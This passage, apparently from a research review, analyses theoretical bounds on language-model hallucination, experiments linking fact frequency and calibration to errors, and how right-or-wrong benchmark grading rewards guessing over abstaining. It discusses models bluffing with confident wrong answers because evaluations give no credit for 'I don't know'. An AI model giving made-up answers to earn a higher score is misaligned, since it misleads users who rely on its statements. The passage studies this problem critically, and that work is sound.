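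The best classifier always accepts the answer about mobile phones and rejects the one about landlines. It mislabels 30% of the examples, so with two options the error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 × 0.30, or 30%. Always answering about mobile phones achieves exactly this rate. More training data cannot reduce the rate, because it would not show what this particular user meant.

A model could avoid these errors by asking which kind of phone the user means. If that question counts as a valid response, each prompt has more than one, and the multiple-choice theorem no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues report that three chatbots gave three different wrong expansions when asked what "PGGB" stands for, whereas a reliable human assistant might have asked for more context. A theory of prompted answers that omits such questions would therefore make some avoidable errors seem unavoidable.

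### Conversations and retrieved documents

In a multi-turn conversation, the prompt for each response includes everything the user and the model have written so far. The prompt distribution therefore depends on the model, even if all users behave the same way. Theorem 1 still applies to any given turn, because μ can be the distribution of conversations that reach that turn. But the training data may contain only conversations without errors, while the model must also respond to conversations that contain its own mistakes.

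Suppose a model errs on 10% of responses when the conversation so far is correct, and on 50% after it has made an error. By the fifth turn, 34% of conversations contain an earlier error, and the error rate for that turn is 23.8%, compared with the 10% estimated from error-free conversations. Users who correct the model could reverse this effect, so its direction depends on them as well as the model.

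*HalluGuard* also addresses the accumulation of errors. The reasoning part of its bound grows exponentially with the length of the generated sequence. If this is an upper limit, as its derivation suggests, actual errors could grow much more slowly. The bound therefore supports the concern that errors accumulate but does not show how quickly.

Retrieval adds documents found by a search system to the prompt. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis also covers models with search, and this is true of Theorem 1, since a prompt can contain any text. If the documents contain the answer and the model uses them correctly, the misclassification rate is low and so is the bound.

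Theorem 2 does not extend to retrieval in the same way, because the right answer is no longer independent of the prompt. Counting singletons by the exact text of the prompt would also be meaningless, because nearly every combination of question and retrieved documents is unique. The singleton rate in such training data could approach 100% even if the model answered every question correctly.

One can instead restrict the argument for arbitrary facts to questions for which the search fails. Suppose the model lacks the answers to 20% of users' questions, and the search finds 90% of those answers. If the model reads the documents correctly and guesses only when the search fails, it errs on about 2% of all questions. Errors in reading long documents, which are common in practice, would add to this figure.

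Retrieval can help even if the documents contain nothing beyond the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that a model may be too small to store every fact it has seen, which would justify consulting a database built from the training data alone. But such a database cannot supply a birthday missing from that data, and Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will remain unanswerable even with a web search. The model must still guess or abstain on those questions.

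## Experiments on fact frequency, calibration and wrong answers

Researchers can test the 2023 bound, which concerns unprompted text, by sampling text freely from a model. To test the 2025 bound, they have to ask the model questions. Most researchers who count facts in training data ask about facts that the data contain, but in both theorems the errors come from facts that the data lack.

### Sampling from models with a controlled monofact rate

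In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns first trained bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from the one before it. Each training statement listed six items from a film database: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They copied each true statement a random number of times, using a Pareto distribution so that a few statements got very many copies. They then drew 10,000 training statements, with replacement, from the enlarged collection. Miao and Kearns varied the monofact rate from 0% to 100% by changing the shape of the distribution. Each model then generated 10,000 statements without a prompt, and any statement outside the true set counted as a hallucination.

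The hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line with the monofact rate, from about 0% to about 50%. At a monofact rate of 100%, the 2023 bound permits a hallucination rate of 50% only if miscalibration is at least about 0.43, after a deduction of 0.07 for sampling error with 10,000 statements. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the monofact rate, but they treated the bound as a guide and did not strictly check it, because the size of each effect varied considerably between models and data sets.

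A bigram model also hallucinates because it picks the year from the genre alone, even when no facts are missing. If the data consist of one comedy from 1999 and another from 2005, each mentioned a hundred times, the monofact rate is zero, but half of the model's statements give the wrong year. The Pareto distributions that lower the monofact rate also concentrate the data on a few films, which leaves fewer films to mix up. So the experiment does not fully separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of a model too simple for its data. Miao and Kearns report that models with more context hallucinate less but show the same overall pattern.

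### Repeating some of the training examples

For their second experiment, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four pretrained language models (T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large) on invented biographies, meaning that they continued the models' training on this new text. They generated 10,000 biographies, each with a name and six other attributes such as birth date and employer, and varied the monofact rate from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured two kinds of error:

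- The hallucination rate is the share of false statements in text that the model generates freely.
- Inaccuracy is the share of prompts, such as a name followed by "'s birthday is", for which the model's most likely completion is wrong.

Both were lower when the data contained fewer monofacts. Miao and Kearns repeated some examples to change miscalibration while keeping the original sample and its monofact rate the same. In one run, with a monofact rate of 27.65%, they trained T5-small normally for two-thirds of the time and then included a random 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Inaccuracy dipped and then settled near its earlier level. Without the repetition, inaccuracy kept falling slowly and the hallucination rate stayed high.

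The two measures can diverge because repetition changes what the model writes about. Suppose each example concerns a different person and the model errs equally often about everyone. If 5% of the examples then appear ten times each, they make up 50 of every 145 examples, or 34%. If the model writes about these people 34% of the time, makes no errors about them, and is otherwise unchanged, its hallucination rate falls by 34%. But if users ask about everyone equally often, the error rate of its answers falls by only 5%. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become predisposed to mention the repeated facts.

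The effect also depended on the model. In both GPT2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. In both T5 models, only late repetition reduced it. Repetition at both stages made little or no difference in any of the four models. The 2023 theorem doesn't predict these differences. The 40% reduction may not be typical of current assistants, because their design is closer to GPT2's than to T5's.

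Miao and Kearns also derive a version of the 2023 bound for cases in which nobody knows the true distribution. They group statements by the probability that the model gives them. They then compare each group's share of the training data with its share of the model's output, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero if all the shares agree. With b groups and n training statements, and without the small term for sparsity, the bound at 99% confidence is

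hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − √(D/2) − √(6 ln 1200 / n) − √((b ln 2 + ln 200) / 2n)

For 200 groups and 10,000 statements, the last two terms add up to 0.15.

As stated, this inequality measures D on the training data, so it fails for a model that repeats random training statements. Each group's share of that model's output equals its share of the data, so D is zero. If half of a million training statements occur only once, the formula gives a minimum hallucination rate of nearly 50%, although the model never states a falsehood. Measuring D on fresh statements would avoid the problem, because the model could not produce about half of them. The experimental results do not depend on this formula, because Miao and Kearns knew the true distribution and calculated miscalibration from it directly.

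Kalai and colleagues cite this study as largely corroborating the relationship between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration. It supports the general pattern for unprompted text. But Miao and Kearns counted repeated statements and biographies rather than answered prompts, and they used the 2023 definition of miscalibration. The error rate for prompts, which matters most for the extension, hardly changed when they raised miscalibration.

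### Asking about facts that the data contain

Studies from 2023 had already linked the accuracy of answers to the frequency of facts. According to *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (2025), Mallen and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and the popularity of the entity in the question, while Kandpal and colleagues compared accuracy with frequency in the pretraining data, retrained models, and compared models of different sizes. *RPDR* (2026) cites the Kandpal study for the finding that even much larger models struggle to memorise facts that rarely appear in the data.

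Open training corpora allow more direct counts. *NanoKnow* (2026) takes questions from two standard collections and counts the documents containing each answer in FineWeb-Edu, the corpus behind the small nanochat models, using a language model to verify each match. Without supporting text in the prompt, nanochat was more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. Accuracy on the rarer answers must therefore have been below 50%, even though the training data contained them all. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the prompt included supporting text, so memory may not explain the whole difference.

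*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) follows the open model OLMo through six stages of pretraining. The probability of correct recall rose roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The correlation appeared early in pretraining and then became stronger.

These results agree with the theory's expectation that models seldom err on facts that many texts repeat. However, they measure how well models learn facts in the training data, while the singleton rate estimates how often users ask for answers missing from it. The algorithm that nearly meets the 2025 bound memorizes every answer in its training data, including those that occur only once. Suppose 20% of users' questions have no answer in the data and another 10% have an answer that occurs once. A calibrated model that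 always gives a date and fails to memorize half of those single answers errs on about 25% of questions, with 20 percentage points due to missing answers and about 5 due to answers it failed to memorize.

Limited memory is one possible cause of the rest. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* tests this with small networks trained to separate facts from non-facts. In a network with 15,145 parameters, some non-facts received the same high confidence as facts, roughly as the paper's theory of optimal memory use predicts. The network performed a classification task like the Is-It-Valid problem and did not generate text or answer questions. The result suggests that a shortage of memory can raise the misclassification rate even when no facts are missing.

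*LMEnt* (2025) reports how many entities, such as people and places, are linked only once in a pretraining corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. About 4.3 million entities have at least one hyperlink pointing to them, and 993,000 of these have exactly one. That is 23% of the linked entities but only 0.9% of the 115 million links. If the links were independent draws, the Good-Turing method would estimate a 0.9% chance that the next link points to an entity not linked before. But many facts about a linked entity can still be missing from the corpus, and writers do not choose links the way users choose questions.

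For most deployed models, nobody outside the company can count facts in the training data. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) therefore uses a public corpus as a stand-in when testing 32 models on 1,094 questions, and describes its frequency results as associations. Even with full access, the prevalence of a particular fact is hard to estimate because modern corpora are so large, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026). *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) searches the RedPajama corpus for word sequences from prompts and answers, but such a search can miss a fact worded differently.

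### Invented people and new facts

When researchers invent the facts, they can count exactly how often each one appears in the training data. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) introduced a widely used set of synthetic biographies of 100,000 people. Each person's attributes are chosen independently at random, except for the city where they work, which is determined by their employer. There are 67,200 possible birth dates. The set is therefore close to the Arbitrary Facts model behind the 2025 bound.

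In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) adapted these biographies and trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch. They measured how well it predicted an attribute after text that gave the person's name and the kind of attribute, which amounts to asking a question. The test biographies used wordings that the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

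The model first learned how common each attribute value was in the whole population. Its performance then stayed level for a period almost proportional to the number of people before it learned facts about individuals. As soon as it learned these facts, it began to make overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. A calibrated model would instead have given each possible value a probability matching its overall frequency.

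Such overconfidence increases δ and weakens the 2025 bound, although the answers are still wrong, as with always answering 1 January in the earlier birthday example. But Zucchet and colleagues trained on a fixed population whose members appear repeatedly, so the missing mass becomes very small and the pretraining loss barely penalises overconfidence about people the model has not seen. Training on a corpus in which new people keep appearing would penalise it, and the model might behave differently.

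*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) controls how many biographies of each person the training data contain. Every biography is newly worded, and some runs mix the biographies with ordinary web documents. A fact counts as recalled if the model's top prediction after a prompt is the first token of the correct value. According to the paper's title, pretraining with four-bit numbers makes models learn rare facts more slowly. Numerical precision does not affect the singleton rate, so this slowdown would be another cause of errors beyond those the bound predicts.

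Further training on new facts can also make old answers worse. According to Uzunoglu and colleagues' summary of a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, models learn fine-tuning examples with new knowledge more slowly than examples that agree with their pretraining, but the new examples, once learned, linearly increase the models' tendency to hallucinate. Zucchet and colleagues similarly found, in their synthetic setting, that training on new people rapidly corrupted what the model had stored about earlier ones. A model can therefore learn a fact in pretraining and still get it wrong after fine-tuning.

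It is hard to know which ordinary facts are new to a model, so *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. It trains models on four kinds of direct question and twelve reasoning tasks about these people, to compare the hallucinations that each kind of training causes.

A model's recall of a fact also depends on the order in which the training data present it. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements that gave a name and then a description. The models could not reliably supply the name when prompted with the description. The tests with synthetic biographies described above would miss this failure because they put the name first in both training and testing. *The Future of Facts* also uses invented facts and asks about each one in two ways. It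 might ask what cures an invented disease, and also whether a particular substance cures it. The second question resembles the Is-It-Valid problem, except that the model itself has to judge the answer.

### The closest test with prompts

Uzunoglu and colleagues both controlled the monofact rate and asked questions in their test of naming materials. They fine-tuned two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. Each first-stage training set had 10,000 examples, and the monofact rate, the share of examples whose combination of elements occurred only once, ranged from 0% to 100%. When they asked gpt-oss-20b about held-out materials from the same database snapshot, a higher monofact rate led to more correct materials that were absent from the training data, but also to more false ones. One would expect this if single occurrences indicate how much remains unseen.

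The result was different for materials that first appeared in a later snapshot. At every monofact rate, 98–99% of the generated materials were absent from the training data, so there was little room for an increase. As the monofact rate rose, correct answers replaced wrong ones, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. A higher monofact rate thus went with fewer errors on prompts from a different distribution, whereas applying the singleton bound to these prompts would have suggested the opposite.

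Uzunoglu and colleagues also checked whether the variety of the training examples could explain their results. They held the number of element combinations at 5,000 in every training set and varied only the share of examples with a unique combination, from 0% to 40%. The number of correct new materials still increased.

They measured calibration by comparing the model's confidence in an answer, estimated from 16 samples, with how often answers at that confidence were right. After one pass through the data, the calibration error was almost constant across monofact rates. After three or five passes, it increased with the monofact rate, and a higher monofact rate no longer led to more correct new materials. Unlike δ, this measure depends on which answers are right.

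Three features of the design prevent a direct comparison with the 2025 bound. First, the prompts include properties and a crystal structure as well as the elements, so two different prompts can share a combination. Second, the training sets were built to have a particular monofact rate instead of being drawn independently from one distribution. If 10,000 examples, each with a different combination, were selected from a database in which a few combinations dominate, the monofact rate would be 100%, but the next random example from the database would probably have a combination already in the training set. Third, the snapshot behind the training data dates from November 2024 and the models' knowledge cutoffs are June and August of that year, so the models' pretraining data may have included some of the held-out materials.

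### What a direct test would require

A direct test of the singleton bound needs

1. a complete record of the training prompts and responses;
2. a count of the prompts answered exactly once, with different wordings of a question treated as one prompt;
3. a measurement of δ;
4. held-out prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts.

For example, one could invent a million people and give each a random birthday. The training set would consist of a million randomly drawn questions about these birthdays, with some people far more likely to come up than others. Each question would be paired with the right date or, at a fixed rate, "I don't know". After training a model from scratch on this set, one would draw new questions in the same way and sample one response to each. The theorem concerns sampled responses, so taking the most likely response, as Miao and Kearns did for their prompts,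 would measure something else.

The examples used to measure δ must be new to the model. Suppose a model memorises its training answers and otherwise responds "I don't know". It gives every response in the training examples a high probability, so δ measured on them appears to be zero. The theorem would then seem to imply errors that the model never makes. New examples include dates the model does not know, so δ measured on them is correctly close to the missing mass.

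The size of the training set also matters, because the 2025 theorem deducts less for sampling error when the set is larger. With 10,000 examples, as in most of the experiments by Miao and Kearns and by Uzunoglu and colleagues, the deduction is 0.90, so the bound would be negative unless more than 90% of the examples were singletons. With a million examples, the deduction is 0.118. A test of that size is feasible, since a million question-answer pairs of 20 tokens each come to 20 million tokens, less than 1% of the *LMEnt* corpus.

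An error rate above the bound would not be very informative by itself, since an untrained model that outputs random dates also exceeds it. A better experiment would train several models on equally large datasets with different singleton rates, then count errors separately for people whose birthdays appear in the data never, once or repeatedly. For the first group, the theory predicts that a model can avoid errors only by increasing δ. If the sum of the error rate and δ fell below the singleton rate by more than the theorem's other subtracted terms allow, some assumption must have failed. For instance, the model might have found a pattern in the supposedly random birthdays.

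The table compares the main experiments with these requirements.

| Study | Sampled or asked | Training prompts known | Singletons counted | δ measured | Held-out prompts from the same distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Kearns, bigram models | Sampled | No prompts used | Whole statements | No, 2023 miscalibration | No prompts used |
| Miao and Kearns, fine-tuned models | Both | Biographies known | Whole biographies | No, 2023 miscalibration | No, recall of biographies |
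| Zucchet and colleagues | Asked | Yes | No | No | New wordings about known people |
| *NanoKnow* | Asked | Documents known | No, 1–5 documents grouped | No | No, standard question sets |
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Asked | For fine-tuning only | Element combinations | No, confidence against accuracy | Yes, in one evaluation |

None of these studies meets all four requirements. The design by Zucchet and colleagues may be the easiest to adapt, because it already involves training from scratch on independent facts and can make some people appear more often than others. One would have to keep introducing new people during training, count the questions answered only once in the training data, and record how often responses exceed the theorem's threshold.

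## Abstention and scoring after pretraining

Theorem 1 guarantees errors only when δ is small. Pretraining encourages a small δ, but post-training doesn't necessarily. Most people put their questions to assistants, which developers have trained further to give responses that a human rater or automatic grader scores highly. Whether an assistant guesses or abstains when it lacks an answer depends largely on how its developer scores guessing and abstaining.

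### From matching text to earning a score

Let g(c, r) be the score of response r to prompt c. Training on scores raises the average score, which is the sum of μ(c) · p̂(r | c) · g(c, r) over all pairs. For each prompt, the model's probabilities weight the scores in this average, so it is highest when the model puts all its probability on a response with the best expected score.

The rescaling argument that keeps δ small in pretraining no longer works. Suppose we again multiply the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a factor s, but now look at the change in the average score. If the model gives these responses a total probability of q for some prompt, the slope at s = 1 for that prompt is

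q(1 − q) · (average score above the threshold − average score below it)

The training distribution p does not appear in this formula. The slope is zero when likely and unlikely responses score equally well, or when all the probability is on one side of the threshold. In either case, δ can have any value.

In the earlier birthday example, a model trained only on scores would learn to give a single response to each question it cannot answer, either a date or "I don't know". Either response makes δ too large for the bound to guarantee anything, so the scoring rule determines whether the model errs on these questions.

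OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning are consistent with this account. But they come from a multiple-choice exam, so they don't show how large δ becomes on open questions, where a model can abstain.

In a December 2025 talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration, and could in principle eliminate hallucination. According to the talk's written summary, post-training makes the problem worse, but nothing in the talk supports this. Vempala criticized current grading for giving a model no reason to abstain.

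### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives every response either 1 point or 0 and gives every abstention 0. They observe that abstaining is never optimal under such a grader, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer being right. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one of the finitely many possible answers has some chance of being right and therefore a positive expected score.

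Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 10% chance of being right, and that a correct answer scores one point while a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero. On 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements, while a model that always abstains scores 0 and makes none.

The observation does not cover tests in which "I don't know" can be the right answer. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that there isn't enough information to tell.

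Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Most came from two widely cited leaderboards, and they added SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair response with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, and one that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a helpful-sounding falsehood. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which increases the reward for bluffing.

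If a model follows the incentive and always answers, its error rate again has a lower bound. Without "I don't know" among its responses, each birthday question has only one valid response, so the multiple-choice theorem applies for any δ. The best possible test-taker under binary grading therefore errs about as often on unseen arbitrary facts as a calibrated base model does. These facts must also be unseen in post-training, because a grader that marks a date as right reveals the answer.

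### Confidence thresholds in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a scoring rule to each question, with an instruction that the model answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If a model's answer is right with probability q, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t, which simplifies to q − t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when q is greater than t. The table gives the expected score of an answer at several levels of confidence.

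| Chance that the answer is right | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. With a penalty of 2, a model should answer whenever its confidence exceeds two thirds.

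Exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Hallucination researchers have also used such penalties, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most did not tell the model about them. They name one exception, by Wu and colleagues in 2025.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because the right level of caution depends on it. Suppose a model can answer 60 of a test's questions with 95% confidence, 20 with 70% and 20 with 10%. Without a stated threshold, its developer has to choose one confidence cut-off for all occasions, and that cut-off determines which of these questions the model answers.

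| Model answers when its confidence exceeds | Expected score at penalty 1 | Expected score at penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62 | −10 |
| 90% | 54 | 30 |
| The threshold in the prompt | 62 | 30 |

Neither fixed cut-off is best for both penalties, but a model that follows the prompt gets the higher score under each. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. (The preprint's definition reverses the inequality, so that the model abstains when it is confident.) They suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. At t = 0.9, fewer than 10% of the answers a model gives should be wrong. Behavioural calibration differs from δ, which one can measure without knowing whether any response is true. A model that gives all the birthdays it knows and abstains on the rest is behaviourally calibrated, but its δ in the running example is 0.20.

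The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error causes, but that harm depends on the application and the user. Kalai and colleagues consider such penalties impractical to set, and argue that an arbitrary or even random threshold still allows objective grading if the prompt states it. They want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule because developers already compete on them.

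### A reward for stated confidence

A model could also give its best answer with a probability that the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues on training models to reason about their own uncertainty.

The Brier score is a standard way to reward honest probabilities. It penalizes a model by the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and this penalty is then subtracted. If its answer is right with probability q, it maximizes its expected score by stating q, and that score is q². For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.01 if the model states 10% and −0.63 if it states 90%. Because q² grows with q, the model still has a reason to give the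 answer most likely to be right.

Under this rule a model never gains by abstaining, since q² is never negative. If asked for a birthday it does not know, it would give a date with a confidence of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues find such statements unnatural and would often prefer that the model abstain, since some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

A low calibration error also doesn't imply few hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, and in mid-2025 that error was above 70% for most models. But Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if it is always wrong, and the worst possible error if it is always right.

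### Open rubrics and an experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues moved their argument about evaluation into the title of the paper's Nature version. Kalai also presented the argument in a lecture at MIT in March 2026. Horokh and Rizzo report that he called a scoring rule stated in the prompt an "open rubric". With a closed rubric, the prompt does not specify how errors will be scored.

Kalai's example of a partial solution was an evaluation that Anthropic used in 2026. It computes a net score, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. This is the rule with t = 0.5, so a model still raises its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% confident. The harm an error does also depends on the setting. A wrong birthday may be harmless in conversation, but not in a hospital that uses birthdays to check which treatment a patient should receive.

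An experiment in the lecture tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. To reduce hallucination, the system asked a model each question twice. If the same model judged that its two answers agreed, the system returned the first, and otherwise it responded "I don't know". The hallucination rate fell, but so did accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. The mitigated models had lower net scores than the originals with a closed rubric but higher net scores with an open one. All four models also abstained more often when the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining.

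Asking a question twice and abstaining when the answers differ reduces errors only if a model's uncertainty makes its answers vary. In the birthday example, two random guesses match one time in 365, so asking twice cuts the error rate from 0.1995 to about 0.0005. If a model always answers 1 January, asking twice does not change its error rate. Post-training that concentrates probability on a single guess would therefore make this check less useful.

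The experiment is good evidence that models from four developers can adjust how often they abstain when told the scoring rules. It changed only the prompts and the way the system used the answers, so it does not show what would happen if developers trained models under open rubrics.

### Error and abstention rates of deployed models

Accuracy alone hides large differences in how often models state falsehoods. In the companion to their preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult, human-written questions, without web search or other tools. The last three columns follow from the first two by arithmetic.

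| Model and test | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Net score | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 1% | 75% | −51 | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 52% | 26% | −4 | 33% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 12.9% | 27.0% | 33.1 | 68% |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. The third row is not directly comparable with the others because the questions are different. Claude Mythos Preview answered a much larger share of its test questions correctly, but when it did not give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about two thirds of the time instead of abstaining.

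The last column is what Artificial Analysis (2025), an organisation that compares language models, calls the hallucination rate in its AA-Omniscience test. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and its main result is a net score from −100 to 100. At the launch in November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported a best score of 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, so that model gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

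By autumn 2026, the lowest hallucination rates on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 66% of the questions correctly in one of its settings. A model with that accuracy has a net score of at least 32 even if it answers every other question wrongly. Progress since 2025 on the net score, which now has a version 1.1, could therefore come from greater knowledge without better abstention. A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself either, because a model that always abstains would have a rate of 0%. An earlier copy of the leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, first with 1%.

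The calibrated algorithm in Theorem 2 never abstains if its training data never do, so its hallucination rate by this measure is 100%. The rate for o4-mini is almost as high, at 99%, but Gemini 4 Argon abstains on about 96% of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Low error rates on hard questions are therefore possible after post-training, which is consistent with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

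The benchmarks cannot test the lower bound itself, because outsiders cannot measure the singleton rate or δ for these models. Their questions are also unusually hard and do not follow any prompt distribution in the training data.

### Objections to the incentive explanation

Kalai and colleagues claim that evaluations cause hallucinations indirectly, because developers compete on accuracy and therefore build models that guess. The survey of ten benchmarks shows that this incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. OpenAI itself released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which trades two points of accuracy on SimpleQA for far fewer errors. A better test would be to train two copies of a base model identically except for the treatment of wrong answers, then compare how often they guess.

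The gain from guessing can also be tiny. A random birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which hardly seems enough to teach a model to guess. Suppose a developer maximises the expected score minus 0.1 times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model, a common way to keep a model from changing too much. The best model under this objective multiplies the base model's odds of giving a date rather than abstaining by e^(10s), where s is the expected score of a date. Binary grading raises these odds by only 3%, while deducting a point for a wrong answer lowers them by a factor of about 20,000. For such questions, binary grading mainly fails to remove guesses that pretraining has already produced. This fits the preprint's explanation that pretraining causes the errors and grading lets them persist, but it does not support the idea that grading creates them. The incentive to guess is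 much stronger when a model has narrowed the answer down to a few candidates.

Kalai and colleagues argue against relying on better models or on separate hallucination tests. They say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because models cannot determine the answers to some questions, and that a few special tests have little effect when hundreds of others reward guessing. The first argument is sound, but the second depends on how much weight developers give each test. Anthropic, for example, publishes net scores, so it evidently gives some weight to abstention.

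The proposed rule also requires a model to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this takes much less computation than answering correctly, and can even be easier for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline every question in that language, whereas one with a little has to estimate its confidence on each question. The argument is convincing for whole subjects that a model lacks, but less so for a single birthday, because a model that has learned most people's birthdays must distinguish those from the ones it would make up, which is the same distinction as in the Is-It-Valid problem.

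People also disagree about which errors the explanation should cover. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) mentions a dispute over what hallucinations are. The proposed rule gives a lucky guess full marks. If a hallucination is defined as a statement without a basis, that guess is still a hallucination, but a score based only on correctness cannot detect it.

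Users rarely state a threshold, so ordinary questions resemble the closed-rubric condition in the SimpleQA experiment, where models abstained less often. A model could follow every threshold it is given and still guess when a user simply asks for a birthday. Developers would have to choose a default level of caution for such questions, because the rule for explicit thresholds does not determine one.
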